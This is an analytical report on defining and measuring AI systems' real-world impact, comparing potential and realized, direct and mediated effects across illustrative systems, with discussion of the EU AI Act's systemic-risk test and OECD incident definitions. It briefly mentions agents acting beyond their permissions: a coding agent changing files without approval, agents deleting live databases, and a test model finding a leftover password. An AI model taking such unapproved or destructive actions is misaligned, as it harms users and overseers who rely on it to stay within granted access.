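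In practical work, manual skill is a further obstacle. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading language models with the safety filters turned off. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

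With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it. Other results suggest a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, people with AI were more likely to get that far. Of the people with AI, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others, although that difference was not quite statistically significant. After seeing the results, the researchers devised an analysis that combined all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

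The conversation records help explain why strong models made so little difference. The models could give participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle the equipment teaches things that text cannot. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones make fewer such mistakes. Better models would remove one obstacle, but novices would still need hands-on practice, so the models' effect through novices may grow more slowly than their scores on biology tests.

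## How each definition changes which systems score high

One way to compare definitions of efficacy is to score the same systems under each. This requires a unit that applies to both self-driving taxis and chatbots. The scores below count events per week, where an event is a trade, a taxi ride, a change to a file or record, or a decision that somebody makes differently. Only events outside a system's own game or test environment count. A trip to hospital counts the same as a change of dinner plans, so the scores are better for comparing definitions than for judging how much each system matters.

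The seven test cases need an eighth, an idle agent. A company has given this agent permission to change any of its customer records, but nobody has ever used the agent.

### Inputs

The potential scores measure the impact each system would have if it ran at full capacity for a week with its present tools, permissions and users, and everyone followed its advice. For the model in the closed test environment, the score is based on the access its developer plans to give it at release. The realized scores leave out anything that would have happened without the system.

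Only the chatbot's row uses published figures. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in February 2026 (eWeek, *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge*, 2026) and was about to reach 1 billion by the middle of the year (The Next Web, *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late*, 2026). *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of OpenAI's study of its users, reports that 28.3% of conversations are for guidance.

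The example assumes one conversation per user per week, which is probably low. Newsio's *OpenAI's ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025) reported over 3 billion messages a day in August 2025, or about 30 per user per week. The row also excludes ChatGPT's current tools because the test case is a chatbot without tools.

In this table, every figure not marked as published is illustrative, including those for the robotaxi fleet:

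| System | What it could do in a week | What it did in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Go program | 1,000 people study its games and could copy a move | 100 of them copy one |
| Chatbot without tools | 1 billion users (published) have one conversation each, 28.3% of conversations are for guidance (published), and everyone follows it | 1% of the conversations for guidance change what the user does |
| Adviser that recommends trades | Clients follow all 20,000 recommendations | Clients make 4,000 trades they would not otherwise have made |
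| Adviser that executes trades | It uses its authority to place 20,000 trades | It places 4,000 trades that nobody would otherwise have made |
| Coding agent at one company | It makes 200,000 changes to files, half of them without approval | It makes 24,000 changes that developers would not have made, half of them without approval |
| Robotaxi fleet | 4,000 cars provide 200 rides each | The cars provide 500,000 rides, a fifth of which would not otherwise have taken place |
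| Strong model in a closed test environment | After release, it takes 10 actions for each of 1 million users, with no approval | Nothing outside the test environment |
| Idle agent | It changes 2 million customer records | Nothing |

### Scores under four definitions

Ranks are in parentheses, and an equals sign marks a tie.

| System | Potential, direct only | Potential, including mediated | Realized, direct only | Realized, including mediated |
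|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go program | 0 (6=) | 1,000 (8) | 0 (4=) | 100 (6) |
| Chatbot without tools | 0 (6=) | 283,000,000 (1) | 0 (4=) | 2,830,000 (1) |
| Adviser that recommends trades | 0 (6=) | 20,000 (6=) | 0 (4=) | 4,000 (4=) |
| Adviser that executes trades | 20,000 (5) | 20,000 (6=) | 4,000 (3) | 4,000 (4=) |
| Coding agent at one company | 100,000 (4) | 200,000 (5) | 12,000 (2) | 24,000 (3) |
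| Robotaxi fleet | 800,000 (3) | 800,000 (4) | 100,000 (1) | 100,000 (2) |
| Strong model in a closed test environment | 10,000,000 (1) | 10,000,000 (2) | 0 (4=) | 0 (7=) |
| Idle agent | 2,000,000 (2) | 2,000,000 (3) | 0 (4=) | 0 (7=) |

The chatbot's rank changes the most between definitions. It scores zero when only direct effects count, because a user has to act on what it writes, and it ranks first when mediated effects count too. It would still rank slightly ahead of the robotaxi fleet for realized impact if only one in 2,800 conversations seeking guidance changed what the user did, instead of one in 100. The ranking is more sensitive to how much the changed decisions matter. The fleet would rank first if fewer than about 1 in 28 of those decisions mattered as much as a taxi ride.

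The chatbot's lead in potential impact is less secure because its score is based on everyone following the advice. If only 1% did, the score would be 2.83 million, below the unreleased model's 10 million.

That model has the highest potential for direct impact but no realized impact. Its potential score depends on the assumption that the developer releases it as planned. With its present access, it would score zero in every column, so the choice of conditions alone can move a system from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

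The idle agent also drops to zero once only realized effects count, but it could become dangerous without a release, since any employee could start using it tomorrow. Two million records is a large but plausible number for one agent. Stein cites mistakes by agents in commercial use that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Comparing the idle agent's two scores is useful to an administrator, because high potential impact is a reason to revoke its permissions and zero realized impact means that nobody relies on them.

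In the last column, even the Go program outranks both of these systems, because a hundred people copied its moves. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention this kind of effect when they write that superhuman play can create opportunities and risks for people who never use the system.

Each of the two financial advisers has caused 4,000 trades of $1,000, moving $4 million. They score the same if mediated effects count, but if only direct effects count, the adviser that executes trades scores 4,000 and the other scores zero.

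Neither result describes the difference between the advisers well. Suppose a fault makes each adviser try to sell 20,000 holdings in one week. The executing adviser sells all of them, for $20 million. If clients treat the faulty recommendations like any others and follow one in five, the recommending adviser causes $4 million of sales, so the clients' judgment has reduced the damage by 80%. Counting only direct effects treats this protection as complete. Potential impact that includes mediated effects leaves the protection out, because it is calculated as if everyone follows the advice. An estimate of expected impact would come closer because it accounts for how often clients follow the advice.

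No system has the same rank in all four columns, but the robotaxi fleet, the coding agent and the executing adviser keep the same order relative to one another. That order depends on the sizes chosen for the example, but all three score above zero in every column because each is in use and acts without human approval at least some of the time.

### One copy or the whole fleet

The chatbot's row covers all its users worldwide, but the coding agent's row covers only one company. If 1,000 similar companies used the same coding agent, its realized impact would be 24 million changes a week, over eight times the chatbot's score.

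The next table breaks realized impact, including mediated effects, into smaller units. It assumes that each running copy of the chatbot's model handles 10,000 users a week.

| System | Whole deployment | One copy | One use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without tools | 2,830,000 | 28.3 (a running copy of the model) | 0.0028 (a conversation) |
| Robotaxi fleet | 100,000 | 25 (a car) | 0.2 (a ride) |

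The chatbot scores 28 times as high as the fleet if we compare whole deployments. The two are nearly level if we compare copies, and a ride scores about 70 times as high as a conversation. The per-copy ranking in the middle column could easily reverse. If each copy of the model handled 5,000 users instead of 10,000, it would score 14.15, and a car would rank above it. A copy is easy to identify for physical machines, but for software it depends on how an engineer has divided the work among servers, which doesn't matter to anyone outside the company.

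Changing the unit reverses the order of these two systems, and so does excluding mediated effects. A single robotaxi, at 25 rides a week, would rank below the Go program in the main table.

The right unit to assess depends on what could go wrong. A blocked sensor affects one car, but a bad software update can affect all 4,000 at once. Stein similarly points out that an alignment failure in a widely used language model carries over to every agent that runs on it. An assessor should therefore treat copies that could fail together as one unit. The per-copy scores in the table are averages, not estimates of what removing one copy would change.

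### The EU's test for systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, gives two routes into this category:

- A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3 defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.
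- The Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel.

The European Commission must consider seven criteria in Annex XIII when deciding whether to designate a model. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to these criteria. Five of them concern the model itself: its size, its training data, the computation used to train it, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its benchmark results. The benchmark criterion also covers the model's autonomy and the tools it can access, and the Commission advises that either can be decisive.

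The remaining two criteria concern reach. They are the number of registered end-users and whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market. The Commission has to presume a high impact once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act is mostly a test of potential impact, and one of its conditions is the number of people a model could affect. Capability is evidence of potential impact. A count of registered users measures reach, but it doesn't show what any of them did. The Act's presumption of high impact would still apply if 10,000 businesses registered and never sent a request.

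The EU AI Act covers realized effects in Article 3, which defines systemic risk partly by "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety and society. It also covers mediated effects, because its definition of an AI system includes software whose recommendations can influence an environment. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a voluntary code of practice that helps providers comply with the Act. Providers that follow the code must assess four specified risks for every model with systemic risk, including harmful manipulation, which causes harm through people.

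Applied to the systems in the table, the test gives these results:

- It could catch the chatbot's model by either route. If the model was too small to qualify on capability, the Commission could still cite its users.
- It misses the Go program and, assuming the cars run on software made only for driving, the robotaxi fleet. A general-purpose model has to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, so the size of a specialized system's effects is irrelevant here.
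- It doesn't distinguish the two financial advisers if they use the same model, because the classification applies to the model and not to the product.
- It can catch the model behind the idle agent, whether or not anyone ever uses that agent.
- It misses the model in the closed test environment while the developer uses it only for research and testing.

The last result is striking because this model has the highest potential for direct impact in the table. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can count as on the market when a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The code of practice also asks providers to assess risks when they decide whether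 to develop or deploy a model, so an assessment can begin before release.

Treating the two advisers identically is a more basic problem for a test of efficacy. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents challenge laws that assume AI affects the world only through its users. They also argue that a model's provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when somebody combines the model with particular tools in a particular setting. The code of practice partly addresses this concern by requiring providers to test models with tools and surrounding software attached, but a provider can't test every combination its customers might build.

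The Act has a separate category for high-risk systems, which does apply to products. Classification depends largely on intended use. The Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials. Under these guidelines, the idle agent could be high-risk without having done anything. The obligations for high-risk systems take effect in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

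### Hazards and incidents

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, separates potential from realized harm more cleanly. After reviewing over 30 frameworks, standards and laws, Perset and Aranda (2024) proposed two definitions in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) kept both definitions.

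An incident requires realized harm, and the words "or indirectly" include harm that occurs through people's actions. The EU's definition of a serious incident contains the same phrase. If a client lost money by following a warning that the recommending adviser had invented, that would be an incident, just as it would if the executing adviser had placed the order itself. Perset and Aranda count financial harm as harm to property. Because indirect harm counts, the chatbot could also cause an incident by giving medical advice that led to someone's injury.

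The definition of an incident sets no minimum size. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. This probably counts as an incident under the definition, although a vending machine can do very little to affect the world. The robotaxi fleet could provide 100,000 extra rides a week for years without appearing in the record if nobody was harmed. A count of incidents is a poor measure of efficacy because efficacy also includes good and neutral effects.

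The OECD's definitions cover a "series of events", and Perset and Aranda explain that smaller incidents could together amount to a serious one. If bad advice cost 50,000 chatbot users $100 each, an investigator could treat the losses as 50,000 minor incidents or as one $5 million incident. The choice of unit therefore affects reports of harm as well as scores of efficacy.

The hazard category can include systems that have done nothing yet. The idle agent would plausibly qualify because one mistaken instruction could damage 2 million records. Perset and Aranda extend the category to features of a system's design, training and operating context. A working password left in the strong model's test environment could therefore be a hazard even if the model never found it. If the model found the password and an administrator revoked it just in time, that would be a near miss, which also counts as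 a hazard.

The word "plausibly" makes the hazard category narrower than potential impact, which doesn't require likelihood. But neither definition sets a probability threshold, so two assessors could agree on what the model might do with the password and still disagree about whether it was a hazard.

The model in the closed test environment could already be involved in an incident. Perset and Aranda point out that developing a system can cause harm before anyone deploys it, for example if training infringes copyright. That harm would result from the developer's conduct rather than the model's actions, so it would not raise the model's efficacy. Incident records are broader than realized impact in this respect because they cover both building and using AI.

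Incident records are also incomplete in practice. The OECD's monitor finds incidents through reports by reputable news outlets, and the OECD plans to accept public submissions later. Journalists are more likely to hear about a driverless car hitting a cyclist than about someone who followed bad advice, so mediated harm is probably underrepresented even though the definition includes it.

### Which definition suits which use

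Screening systems before release requires a definition of efficacy that counts potential impact, including mediated effects. If only realized impact counted, a model in a closed test environment would pass automatically, and if only direct impact counted, so would every chatbot, including one that was extremely good at manipulating people.

The assessor should state the conditions, report direct and mediated impact separately, and try several levels of uptake. Full uptake is a reasonable assumption for a worst case, but using it alone would put any popular chatbot at the top of the list. If there is enough evidence to estimate probabilities, expected impact can help decide which systems to examine first.

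A screening result applies only to the configuration tested. A coding agent that passed its screening with access to one folder needs another screening before it gets access to a company's live database.

Realized impact, including mediated effects, is the better definition for judging afterwards what an agent has done. If someone loses their savings on a trade, the loss is the same whether the agent placed the order or persuaded them to place it. Potential impact would be unfair because it would blame an idle agent for damage to records that nobody had touched.

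Accounts of harm should still record how each harm happened, because the remedy depends on it. A spending limit might prevent the executing adviser from causing a second loss, while the recommending adviser may need to give better warnings or more accurate advice. Perset and colleagues considered 88 possible criteria for incident reports, including the system's level of autonomy, and settled on 29, seven of which are mandatory.

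Harms should also be recorded separately from benefits. If a robotaxi injures a pedestrian, the injury belongs in the record even if the fleet has prevented ten other injuries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists uses for such records, including preventing repeated harms, testing whether safeguards work and estimating risks for insurance. An insurer also needs the number of rides, because twenty injuries in a thousand rides call for a much higher premium than twenty in a million.

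Potential impact fits best in philosophy, where the aim is to describe what kind of agent something is. An AI agent is still an agent when nobody is using it, just as a person is still an agent while asleep. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that an entity unable to influence its environment is not an agent. If influence meant realized impact, a system that had never been used would become an agent when somebody first used it, even though what it could do had not changed.

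Whether philosophers should count mediated effects depends on what they want to describe. Direct impact is the better measure of self-sufficiency. A description of power in general should include mediated effects, because directing other people is one of the main ways humans change the world. Counting only direct impact would rank a general below each of the soldiers who follow the general's orders. A profile that gives both figures avoids this problem and can serve either purpose.
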